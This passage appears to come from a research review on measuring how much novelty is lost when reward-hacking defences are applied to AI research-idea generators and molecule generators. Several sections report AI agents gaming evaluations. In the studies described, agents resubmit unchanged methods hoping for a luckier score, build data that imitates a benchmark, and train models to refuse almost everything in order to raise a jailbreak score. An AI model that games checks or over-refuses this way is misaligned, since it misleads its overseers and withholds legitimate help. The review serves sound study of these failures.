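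In extra runs on sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and power seeking, an agent could train a model only if a Claude Sonnet 5 judge rated its proposal above 60 out of 100 for surprise. A rejected proposal used up one attempt, and the agent could resubmit any number of times.

| Measure | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the best method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
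| Novelty of the best method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of researchers' own ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Higher | About the same |
| Behavioral audit with the filter | Worse, and barely better than the untrained model | Much safer |

The audit used Petri, a tool designed to provoke bad behavior in simulated conversations. The agents never optimized the audit result, so it works somewhat like a gold reward, with the benchmark score as the proxy. On sycophancy, the filter raised the benchmark score while the audit result got worse, as one would expect from overoptimization. On power seeking, the audit result improved a lot while the benchmark score didn't change. These are only two problems, and a single lucky or unlucky winning method could account for either result.

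The experiment also doesn't measure how a defense against hacking affects novelty, because a filter that requires novelty isn't such a defense. It measures how forcing novelty affects quality. An agent could even hack the filter by rewording a proposal until the judge rates it as surprising. This should be harder because the judge rates only the core training mechanism, but the novelty scores in the table also came from language models, so they can't rule it out.

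Chen and colleagues looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) pooled across their runs. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would give it a better score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark. Comparing cheating with and without the filter would not help much at this rate, because an agent tries roughly 150 methods and only about four would be cheats. Distinguishing a rate of 2.4% from one of 1.2% would take around 1,900 methods in each condition.

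Another experiment in the same study included an actual defense. Agents that optimized a single jailbreak benchmark could raise their score by making the model refuse almost everything, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that refused too many harmless requests. This check clearly removed hacks. On one benchmark, the methods it rejected had closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, while those it accepted had closed 28.6%. Of 453 methods, 405 passed both this check and the tests of general capability. Every method has a written description, so judges could rate how surprising the 48 rejected methods and the 405 accepted ones are. If the rejected methods that did not rely on over-refusal were unusually surprising, the checks would have removed some novelty along with the hacks.

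### Novelty against feasibility

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) plots originality against feasibility for five ways of generating research ideas. Each system wrote up to five ideas for each of 40 scientific keywords, and three language models scored the ideas from 1 to 10. The models scored originality from memory, but for a second measure, methodological novelty, they read up to ten related papers and estimated how much of the proposed method someone had already applied to the same task.

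The first number in each table cell is for the system running on GPT-5.4, and the second is for the same system on GLM-5.2. The Research Ideation Agent is the generator from the 2024 study that compared a model's ideas with those of 49 researchers. CAR is Yu and colleagues' own system.

| System | Originality | Feasibility | Methodological novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 6.38 / 5.60 | 4.38 / 3.76 | 5.36 / 4.87 |
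| Research Ideation Agent | 7.16 / 6.45 | 4.37 / 3.40 | 6.88 / 6.58 |
| CAR | 6.75 / 6.89 | 4.97 / 4.59 | 6.63 / 6.74 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 6.13 / 6.29 | 6.02 / 5.39 | 6.23 / 6.44 |
| AI Scientist | 4.69 / 5.66 | 7.90 / 6.29 | 5.81 / 6.16 |

A system is on the Pareto front if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. With GPT-5.4, every system except the single prompt is on the front. With GLM-5.2, the Research Ideation Agent is also off the front, because CAR beats it on both measures.

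The size of the trade-off depends heavily on how one measures novelty. Moving from the most original system on the front to the most feasible one loses about 0.70 points of originality for each point of feasibility gained with GPT-5.4, and 0.72 with GLM-5.2. The same moves lose only 0.30 and 0.34 points of methodological novelty, which judges score after reading related papers. The judges scoring originality work from memory, and may be marking ideas down partly because they sound easy to carry out.

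Each point on this front is a different system, which makes the slope hard to interpret. The systems differ, for example, in the kind of research they propose. Annotators found that all 24 ideas they sampled from the Research Ideation Agent proposed a new method, compared with 5 of the 24 from AI Scientist, where the rest were mostly studies and datasets. The trade-off is probably real, since ideas that experts rated as more novel in the 2024 study also tended to get lower feasibility ratings.

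Yu and colleagues also switched a quality check on and off within one system, which is closer to testing a defense. CAR develops an idea through a series of edits to a graph of the literature, and a program rejects edits that break certain structural rules. It rejected 218 of 1,656 attempted edits. Removing the check changed methodological novelty from 6.63 to 6.68 with GPT-5.4 and from 6.74 to 6.64 with GLM-5.2, and neither change is larger than its standard error. The check therefore caused no detectable loss of novelty, although the experiment could easily have missed a loss of 0.1 or 0.2 points. The check was also mild, since many of the rejected edits only lacked a description or a label, which the agent then added.

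Feasibility ratings may not predict which ideas will work. The judges considered CAR's ideas less feasible than AI Scientist-v2's. But when the same program carried out ideas from both systems on eight machine-learning tasks, CAR won 75.0% of its comparisons with other systems and AI Scientist-v2 won 56.2%. The judges had rated different ideas, so the comparison is indirect. A run may also score well without using the proposed idea. On one task, a run scored well although a text search of 100 saved versions of the code found no trace of the training mechanism CAR had proposed.

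### Novelty against coherence

Varying one setting within a single system avoids the problem of comparing different systems. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built a setting of this kind, which trades coherence for novelty. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring "idea atoms", such as a training technique or an evaluation procedure, and treated a research idea as a combination of three atoms. One model scores a combination's coherence, C, by how plausibly the atoms would appear together in a paper. Another scores its unavailability, U, by how far it lies from the past work of the researchers closest to it. After converting both scores to standard deviations from the average, z_C and z_U, the system ranks each combination by

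F = (1 − β) · z_C + β · z_U

This β sets the weight on unavailability relative to coherence and is unrelated to a KL penalty. At β = 0, the system picks the combinations that look most like existing papers (coherence), and at β = 1 it picks those that current researchers are least likely to propose (unavailability). Artiles and colleagues chose 0.7 after comparing originality and coherence at different values. At that value, a gain of one standard deviation in unavailability offsets a loss of 2.3 standard deviations in coherence.

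Coherence in this sense is a poor guide to hacking. "Consensus-calibrated epistemic aggregation", a renamed majority vote, would break down into atoms that appear together in many papers, so it would count as highly coherent, while a good idea that joins two distant fields might not. The unavailability score should catch the renamed idea because it depends on what researchers have already worked on, not on the name.

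Hacking can occur in this system even though no policy is learning from a reward. The system scores all 3,353,896 combinations and keeps the best 300. That is a KL divergence of 9.3 nats from choosing at random, well above the 5.9 nats of best-of-1000 sampling. With this much selection, some of the 300 are probably there because one of the two models scored them incorrectly. Experts could inspect the top combinations at several values of β and count these errors, which would supply the missing axis without any training. At β = 0.7, the ideas matched the average human rating of the strongest competing system, which offers some reassurance.

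Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict later research. Using only data from before 2025, they selected less than 1% of the possible combinations and recovered those that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly novel combinations, giving weight to unavailability raised recovery to 3.24 times chance. This is good evidence that the scores track what researchers go on to do, but the test did not measure the quality of the resulting papers.

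### Novelty against accuracy

In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) compared theories with evidence published later, a method they call backtesting. They asked GPT-4.1 for theories on 100 topics in AI and language processing, with instructions that stressed either accuracy or novelty. In half of the conditions, the model also received recent papers. A language model then worked out what each law in a theory predicted and looked for evidence in papers published between July and December 2025.

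| Instructions | Recent papers supplied? | Novelty (1 to 10) | Specificity (1 to 10) | Laws with any relevant evidence | Share of evidence in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | 5.8 | 5.3 | 45% | 0.88 |
| Accuracy | Yes | 5.8 | 6.5 | 51% | 0.90 |
| Novelty | No | 6.3 | 7.9 | 4% | 0.34 |
| Novelty | Yes | 6.1 | 8.0 | 16% | 0.61 |

When recent papers were supplied, asking for novelty raised the novelty score by only 0.3 points and lowered the share of favorable evidence from 0.90 to 0.61. That is a large drop for a small gain, but only 16% of the novel laws had any relevant evidence within six months, and the rest could be true or false. The novel laws were also more specific, which made them easier to contradict.

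A generator could even hack this kind of accuracy by proposing safe, obvious laws. For example, there would be plenty of evidence for a law stating that larger models usually outperform smaller ones, but researchers would learn nothing from it. Some of the accuracy-focused laws may have scored well because they were safe in this way. If so, a defense that removed them would lower accuracy and raise novelty.

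The comparison between the two novelty-focused conditions is more interesting. Supplying recent papers nearly doubled the share of favorable evidence, from 0.34 to 0.61, while novelty fell by just 0.2 points. If the papers are seen as a defense against unsupported claims, that defense sacrificed little novelty. The comparison is weak, though, because only 34 of the laws written without papers had any relevant evidence, and a language model assigned the novelty scores.

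Statistical testing gives something much closer to a hacking rate. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExperiGen, which proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them while controlling for other explanations. Earlier systems accepted any hypothesis that predicted new examples well, including some whose explanations were wrong. One was that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" identifies Republican speakers in the US Congress. The phrase is tied to whichever party holds the majority, and the pattern reverses in some sessions.

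Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses found that fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's were false discoveries, compared with 20–25% for the earlier systems. Professors rated 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about persuasion and found 22 (88%) moderately or strongly novel. Some novel hypotheses clearly passed the strict testing, but how many it removed is unknown because the ratings cover only hypotheses that ExperiGen produced.

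ExperiGen also has a natural setting to vary, the significance level α. It revises each hypothesis up to T times and accepts a version only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) is below α/T. With α = 0.05 and five revisions, the limit is 0.01. Repeating the search with several values of α and having professors rate the accepted hypotheses would produce a curve of false discoveries against novelty. Like a hack, a false discovery is an output that passed a test it should have failed, although it can happen purely by chance.

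### The closest match, in molecule design

Drug designers constantly face this problem because they train generators to propose molecules that a model predicts will work, and the model is reliable only for molecules similar to those in its training data. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* notes that predicted activity may be less certain for more novel molecules. A common defense is to keep the generator inside the model's "applicability domain", the region of chemical space where its predictions should be reliable.

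In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) made the size of this region adjustable. Their system, DyRAMO, compares each new molecule with the most similar training molecule and gives no reward if the similarity is below a threshold. It uses Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. DyRAMO runs the generator repeatedly with different thresholds and looks for the ones that best combine reliable predictions with good predicted properties.

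Yoshizawa and colleagues applied the method to drugs that block EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target. The final thresholds were 0.66 for activity against the protein, 0.55 for stability in the body and 0.43 for the ability to cross membranes. Without any thresholds, the predicted properties improved but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs, which they describe as reward hacking.

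They also plotted reliability against predicted properties for the thresholds they tried. This plot doesn't show hacking reduction against lost novelty, although it varies the strength of a defense and includes a measure of distance from known molecules. Reliability here is just similarity to the nearest training molecule, so higher reliability means lower novelty. A threshold of 0.66 means that no rewarded molecule can be more than 0.34 away from the nearest one in the activity data. The predicted properties are the proxy reward, so nothing in the plot independently measures whether a distant molecule would really fail. If distance alone makes a molecule a hack, then reducing hacking reduces novelty by definition.

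Similarity is also an imperfect guide to reliability, because nearly identical molecules sometimes have very different effects. The thresholds still allowed good molecules. After Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data, DyRAMO proposed one of them, gefitinib, which was new only to the predictor.

*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (Medina and Janet, 2026) comes much closer, because it measures false hits separately from similarity. The reward was a predictor of EGFR activity trained on 800 molecules, and the gold judge was a second predictor trained on 36,220. A "hit" was a molecule with a new core structure that scored well on every objective, and it was a false hit if the gold judge's prediction contradicted that result.

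Without a defense, the policy found molecules that the small predictor overrated by about 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, making them look roughly eight times as potent as they were by the gold judge's estimate. The error grew during training. Medina and Janet tried two defenses, separately and together. One added the predictor's certainty to the reward. The other left the reward unchanged and gave molecules with uncertain predictions less influence on each training update. The second worked better here, with the most hits overall and the fewest false ones. At best, the defenses raised the share of hits that were real from 0.5 to 0.75 and nearly doubled the number of real hits.

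Medina and Janet also tracked how similar each policy's molecules were, on average, to the training molecules. In another experiment, with a different type of predictor, similarity rose during training even without a defense, but it rose faster with one, so the defended policies moved toward familiar chemistry sooner. The total number of hits stayed about the same with the defense, but more of them were reliable.

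An artificial version of the task makes the effect easier to see, because the true value of every molecule is known. The reward was a simple chemical property plus random noise, with a standard deviation of

σ = 0.1 + 0.9d

where d is the distance from the training data on a scale from 0 to 1. With no noise, the policy's molecules stayed at an average distance of about 0.5. Adding certainty to the reward brought the distance down to 0.2 within 5,000 steps and nearly halved the number of false hits. Using both defenses moved the policy toward familiar molecules even faster, but in several experiments it then found far fewer hits. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that too much defense can cost useful discoveries.

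The undefended policy also drifted toward the training data once the reward was noisy, although it never reached 0.2. Comparing the defended policy with the noise-free one would therefore attribute to the defense a loss that the noisy reward partly caused. The drift may not occur with research ideas, because a learned judge that consistently overrates grand names gives the policy a stable error to exploit, which random noise does not.

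Medina and Janet show false hits and similarity in separate charts over the course of training. Putting the final values on one pair of axes would give four points, for no defense, each defense alone and both together. That would be a version of the missing plot, with three caveats:

- The points would mostly compare different defenses, and a proper curve needs one defense at several strengths.
- The similarity scores use the predictor's own training molecules as the reference pool. A molecule can be far from those 800 and still be well known to chemists.
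- The gold judge learned from known molecules too. It may wrongly reject some that are both unusual and effective, and each of these would count as a false hit, which would make novelty look more like hacking than it is.

Chemists can get around the last problem by synthesizing and testing a sample of the rejected molecules. The equivalent for research ideas would be to carry out some of the proposals that a defense rejected. Each would take a researcher roughly 100 hours, if the earlier execution study is a guide.

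## What can make a measured novelty cost misleading?

An experiment that plots hacking and novelty together can still misjudge how much novelty a defense removes, or even whether it removes or adds novelty. Hacks can make the undefended policy look more original than it is, judges can prefer one policy's writing style, and random error can hide a real loss. Each problem has a fairly simple remedy, but applying all of them takes about eight times as many expert reviews as the 2024 study of human and machine ideas used.

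### Hacks can look novel

Suppose raters score 100 ideas from each of two policies on a ten-point novelty scale. The undefended policy writes 40 hacks, which get an 8 because of their unfamiliar vocabulary, and 60 honest ideas, which get a 5. Its average is 6.2. The defended policy writes 10 hacks and 90 honest ideas with the same scores, so its average is 5.3. The apparent novelty cost is 0.9 points, even though the defended policy's honest ideas are as novel as the undefended policy's and there are 30 more of them.

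If h is the share of hacks, a policy's average novelty is

h · (novelty of hacks) + (1 − h) · (novelty of honest ideas)

Removing hacks therefore lowers the average when hacks score higher than honest ideas and raises it when they score lower. If the raters had recognized the hacks and given them a 2, the undefended policy would average 3.8. A defense that cut hacks to 10 in every 100 ideas but also lowered honest ideas from 5 to 4.5 would average 4.25. Novelty would appear to rise by 0.45 points even though the honest ideas had become less novel.

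Language-model judges often fail to detect hacks. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 15 versions of each of 600 ideas from conference papers. Some pairs of versions set a solid idea in plain language against a weak one presented persuasively. On average, four general-purpose judges gave the solid idea the higher score only 55% of the time, counting ties as failures. When the judges saw no related literature, the rate ranged from 1% for Llama-3.1-8B to 94% for Qwen3.5-4B.

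The remedy is to label the hacks and compare only honest ideas, but the labels have to be accurate. In the first example, labelers who missed a quarter of the hacks would leave 10 among the undefended policy's ideas labeled honest and 2 or 3 among the defended policy's. The average novelty scores would be 5.43 and 5.08, a false novelty cost of 0.35. Labelers can also mistake a strange but good idea for a hack, which removes the kind of idea whose loss the experiment should detect. They should therefore work without knowing which policy produced an idea or how novel it was rated. One useful check is to rewrite a high-scoring idea plainly, without padding or new names for old methods, and see whether the reward model still scores it highly.

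### Reward training narrows ideas on its own

Anyone who compares a defended policy only with the untrained model will blame the defense for narrowing that reward training causes even without the defense, such as the convergence on two simple tricks that Si and colleagues saw. For example, the untrained model might produce 40 distinct kinds of idea per 100 attempts, the undefended policy 15 and the defended policy 22. The defense then seems to lose 18 kinds of idea, although the defended policy produces 7 more than the undefended one.

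Comparing novelty only before and after training can hide a cost. In *Debate as Reward*, experts' average novelty rating rose to 3.43 after training. If the same training with a more lenient judge would have reached 3.6, the strict panel of judges lowered novelty by 0.17 points relative to that alternative, even though novelty rose during training.

A defense's novelty cost is the difference in novelty between two policies trained with the same requests, reward data and settings, one with the defense and one without. The untrained model is also worth including because it shows how much reward training alone changed novelty.

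### Equal KL divergence is not equal optimization

Comparing methods at the same KL divergence can mislead because they may be at different stages of optimization. At 4 nats, best-of-n sampling may already have reached its peak gold reward, while reinforcement learning, which needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain, has barely improved. Reinforcement learning will then appear to reduce novelty if optimization raises it at first, or to protect novelty if optimization lowers it.

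Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Proxy reward is less useful for comparing defenses, because many defenses change it. For instance, an ensemble's lowest score is not on the same scale as a single reward model's score. It is safer to train with each defense at several strengths and compare policies that have the same gold reward, taken from the part of training where gold reward is still rising.

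Matching on gold reward requires measuring it accurately. In the earlier invented table of training runs, the undefended policy's novelty rose from 3.0 to 3.4 as its gold reward rose from 0.40 to 0.60. An error of 0.05 in gold reward would shift the estimated novelty cost by 0.1, half of the 0.2-point cost in that example.

A gold score that includes novelty also hides part of the loss, because two policies with equal gold scores will then tend to have similar novelty. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' novelty scores correlated strongly with their overall scores, but the correlation was only 0.36 with expected effectiveness and −0.07 with feasibility. A gold score that combines effectiveness and feasibility would therefore hide less of the loss than an overall rating would.

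### Judges can favor their own model family

Experiments often use one model in several roles, as the tests of TIGER's components did with GPT-5.6 Terra, and that model may favor text like its own.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. To control for answer quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

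All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. That figure slightly overstates the bias, because each judge that moves its own answer up pushes other answers down. If all eight were equally biased, each would be raising its own answer by about 1.07 positions. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names does not fix it.

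The bias can extend to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had older open models from four families judge pairs of answers, and no model judged its own answers. Answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family as the model that wrote them than from judges in other families.

Not every study finds that judges favor their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference in three families after adjusting for question difficulty and answer quality. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favored their own families, by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was harsher on its own by 2.8%. Developers should therefore measure the bias of the judges they use.

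In a novelty-cost experiment, both policies usually start from the same model, so a judge's constant preference for that model's family cancels out. The preference can still skew the comparison when one policy's writing is more familiar to the judge than the other's. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a same-family answer as to each token of other answers, and that adjusting for this familiarity removed 61% of the measured family effect. Familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the bias, because in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favored their own outputs when the comparison covered only text they found highly predictable. This preference was clear on a coding test but barely present on a medical one.

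A KL penalty keeps a policy's writing close to the starting model's, so a judge from the starting model's family may favor the defended policy and understate the loss of novelty. A judge from the reward model's family may instead overstate the loss, because the undefended policy had more freedom to learn what that family rewards.

The best precaution is to use different model families for the policy, the reward model and the final judges. To measure any remaining bias, a developer can give the same ideas from the defended and undefended policies to judges from several families. If a judge from the reward model's family scores the undefended policy 0.8 points higher and outside judges score it 0.3 points higher, 0.5 points of the gap depend on the choice of judge. Comparing how one judge rates its own family and other families doesn't work as well, because the difference also reflects the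 quality of the answers. By that method, the Qwen judge in Awuni and colleagues' study seemed to favor its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all. With the answers held fixed, the estimate was 7.6 points for both judges.

### Judges reward confidence and polish

Some defenses change how a policy writes. A penalty for unsupported claims should make proposals more cautious, and a length penalty makes them shorter. If judges mistake these changes for a loss of originality, the measured novelty cost will be too large.

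*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how confident wording affects reviews. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference submissions in a confident style and in a cautious one, instructed to keep the scientific content the same. Six language models then reviewed both versions, and all six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. Its average scores were 4.6 out of 10 for confident versions and 4.2 for cautious ones. Rewriting papers to sound more, or less, as if a native English speaker wrote them had no consistent effect.

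Cautious wording seems to lower a paper's scores more than confident wording raises them. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions clearly above the originals. In a further test, adding hedges such as "may" and "appears" to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewers tested. These are overall scores, so the effect on novelty ratings could be smaller.

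In Ji and colleagues' experiment on research ideas, changing only the style altered 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30 when all 600 ideas were ranked. Clarity and feasibility scores moved the most, which suggests that novelty scores are less sensitive to style. Telling the judge to watch for style did not help. A small model trained to flag stylistic tricks raised the share of solid ideas that beat weak ones packaged with such tricks from 55% to 90%, but style still changed scores almost as much as before.

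Formatting and polish can also affect ratings. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five language models chose text with headings and bullet points over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, while two people did so 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language-model reviewers gave human-written papers higher scores when another model had polished more of the text. Papers about the limitations of existing systems also got lower scores than comparable papers, so a defense that encourages candor about weaknesses could lower a policy's ratings.

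A judge that reads only the proposal can also reward a policy for leaving out earlier work, since, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out, it may penalize an idea for citing its predecessors. In the paper's comparison of 26 pairs of ideas, one side won on novelty by 19 to 3 when the judge saw only the text. The margin shrank to 13 to 9 when the judge had to check each novelty claim against earlier papers. A defense that makes a policy more faithful to the literature would be at a disadvantage with a judge that sees only the text.

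Rewriting all ideas with one outside model, to the same template and length, removes much of this bias. The rewriting might also remove an unusual detail, so someone should compare each result with the original, as one author did for the human ideas in the 2024 study. A developer can then rewrite about 50 ideas from each policy in the other policy's style. If the judge's scores change by 0.3 points, about 0.3 points of a measured cost could be due to style. For pairwise judgments, the judge should see each pair in both orders, since Awuni and colleagues' judges changed their choice in 55% of cases when the order changed.

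### The reference pool may be out of date

A reference pool that leaves out recent papers makes ideas from those papers look new. Suppose an undefended policy and a defended policy each produce 100 ideas. In a pool that ends a year ago, 50 of the undefended policy's ideas and 35 of the defended policy's have no close match, so the measured novelty cost is 15 ideas. If 20 of those 50 and 5 of those 35 match papers from the past year, an up-to-date pool would leave each policy with 30 new ideas, and the measured novelty cost would be zero.

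An old comparison pool favors whichever policy draws more on recent work. When the reward encourages ideas like those in recent papers, as in *Debate as Reward*, that will probably be the undefended policy, because a KL penalty keeps the defended policy closer to the older ideas it started with. The defense would then appear to reduce novelty more than it does.

The size of the comparison pool also affects the score. Using relative neighbor density, Liu and Zhai found that in 57% of cases, a paper scored as less novel against later work than against the full pool of earlier work. When they cut the earlier pool to the same size as the later one, the figure fell to 28%.

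The pool of papers that both policies share should therefore end as close as possible to the day of the evaluation. Scoring the ideas a second time against a pool that ends at the starting model's training cutoff would show how much of the apparent novelty comes from recent papers. Both pools should be the same size so that size doesn't affect the comparison.

### Averages can hide the best ideas

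A laboratory that carries out one idea in a hundred cares about the best ideas, and a defense can remove these even as average novelty rises. Suppose that 90% of an undefended policy's honest ideas have a novelty of 5 and 10% have a novelty of 9, for an average of 5.40. With the defense, 99% have a novelty of 5.4 and 1% have a novelty of 9, for an average of 5.44. The defense raises the average slightly, but the chance that a batch of ten contains an idea with a novelty of 9 falls from 65% to 10%, and the expected novelty of the batch's best idea falls from 7.6 to 5.7.

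Developers should therefore report a high percentile, such as the 90th, along with the average. They should also report the novelty of the idea that best-of-n sampling would choose, since that is often the idea a user sees. This doesn't require a new batch for every n. If a developer has N ideas in order from the lowest to the highest reward and v_i is the novelty of the idea in position i, the expected novelty of the best of n is

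Σ v_i · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), for i = n to N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each weight is the chance that idea i has the highest reward in a random group of n. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind to get results for many values of n from one set of samples.

Picking the ideas with the highest novelty ratings causes a different problem, because some ratings are high by chance. With as much disagreement as in the 2024 study, the highest of ten single ratings would be about 2.5 points above the average even if all ten ideas were equally novel. To avoid this, one group of raters should choose the top ideas and another should score them. High percentiles also need larger samples. If ratings follow a bell curve, estimating the 90th percentile as precisely as the average takes about three times as many ideas.

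### How many ratings does a comparison need?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/δ²

independent ratings for each policy, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. For a difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, that is about 203. The published figures are close to this assumption. The standard deviation of novelty ratings for the language model's ideas was 1.76 in the 2024 study, which gives 195 ratings, and 1.75 after researchers had carried out the ideas, which gives 192.

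These calculations assume that every rating is independent, but ratings tend to be similar when they are of the same idea or come from the same lenient or strict reviewer. Si and colleagues estimated that differences between ideas contributed 0.41 to the variance of novelty scores and differences between reviewers 0.80, out of a total of about 3.1. Two ratings of the same idea therefore correlate at about 0.13, and two ratings by the same reviewer at about 0.26. If ratings fall into groups of m, with a correlation of r within each group, the number of ratings required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r.

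| Design | Ratings needed per policy |
|---|---|
| Every rating independent | 195 |
| Three ratings per idea, each from a different reviewer | 250 |
| Ten ratings per reviewer, all for the same policy | 650 |
| Three ratings per idea, with each reviewer rating both policies equally | 200 |

The last design needs only about 65 ideas per policy, because a strict reviewer lowers both averages by the same amount.

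Ignoring clusters can produce false findings. In the execution study, Si and colleagues first treated all 181 reviews as independent, and the researchers' projects scored significantly higher than the language model's on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. When they averaged the reviews of each project and compared the 43 projects, none of these differences was significant.

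Ideas also cluster by topic. If the true novelty cost varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.5, an experiment with seven topics has a standard error of at least 0.19, however many ideas it includes. Detecting a half-point difference requires a standard error of about 0.18, and therefore more topics. Ideas cluster by training run too, since two runs with identical settings can converge on different ideas. A thousand ideas from one defended run and one undefended run can show that those two policies differ, but not that the defense caused the difference.

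Repeating a language model's rating removes only that model's inconsistency. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same papers ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### One experiment with all the controls

A developer could combine these controls to test a KL penalty at four strengths. They would train three policies at each strength and three with no penalty, for a total of 15 runs, and also compare them with the untrained model. The policy, the reward model and the outside judges would all come from different model families.

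The developer saves each policy at regular intervals, and the outside judges score every saved version for expected effectiveness and feasibility, which gives its gold reward. The developer then picks a gold reward that all the runs reach and compares the first version of each policy to reach it. If a strong penalty keeps a run's gold reward far below that of the others, the developer plots that run at its own gold reward but leaves it out of the matched comparison.

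The untrained model and the policies from the five training settings then answer the same 100 requests, with 16 ideas for each request. The three runs at each setting split the requests equally. For each request, two experts read the ideas from each setting in random order, without knowing their source, until they find one that isn't a hack. Using one such idea per request also keeps easy topics, which may attract fewer hacks, from dominating the results. An outside model rewrites each selected idea to a standard template and length, and someone checks that its content has not changed.

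Three other experts rate each idea's novelty using an up-to-date literature search, and each expert rates the ideas from all six sources for the same request. Experts rate novelty because Sinhahajari and colleagues found that language-model judges can reverse experts' preferences about it. The developer also tests whether the defense loses the best ideas. For the undefended policy and for one penalty strength chosen in advance, an outside judge picks the top honest idea of 16, and experts rate it.

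| Part of the experiment | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 settings × 3 runs | 15 runs |
| Ratings of typical ideas | 6 sources × 100 requests × 3 experts | 1,800 |
| Ratings of the best of 16 | 2 sources × 100 requests × 3 experts | 600 |
| Hack labels, if a quarter of the ideas are hacks | About 1,070 ideas × 2 experts | 2,100 |

At the 2024 study's rates of $25 and 32 minutes per review, the 2,400 ratings would cost $60,000 and take 1,280 hours. If each hack label cost $10, the labels would add about $21,000, and computing would be extra.

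With 100 requests, and a cost that varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for typical ideas would be about 0.15. The experiment then keeps its 80% chance of detecting a half-point cost only if the average novelty of repeated training runs has a standard deviation of no more than about 0.11. The developer can roughly estimate this standard deviation by first training several undefended policies and having outside judges score their ideas. If it is 0.3, three runs per setting could reliably detect only a cost of at least about 0.8 points. Detecting a half-point cost would then take more than 20 runs per setting, and hiring more raters would do little to reduce that number.
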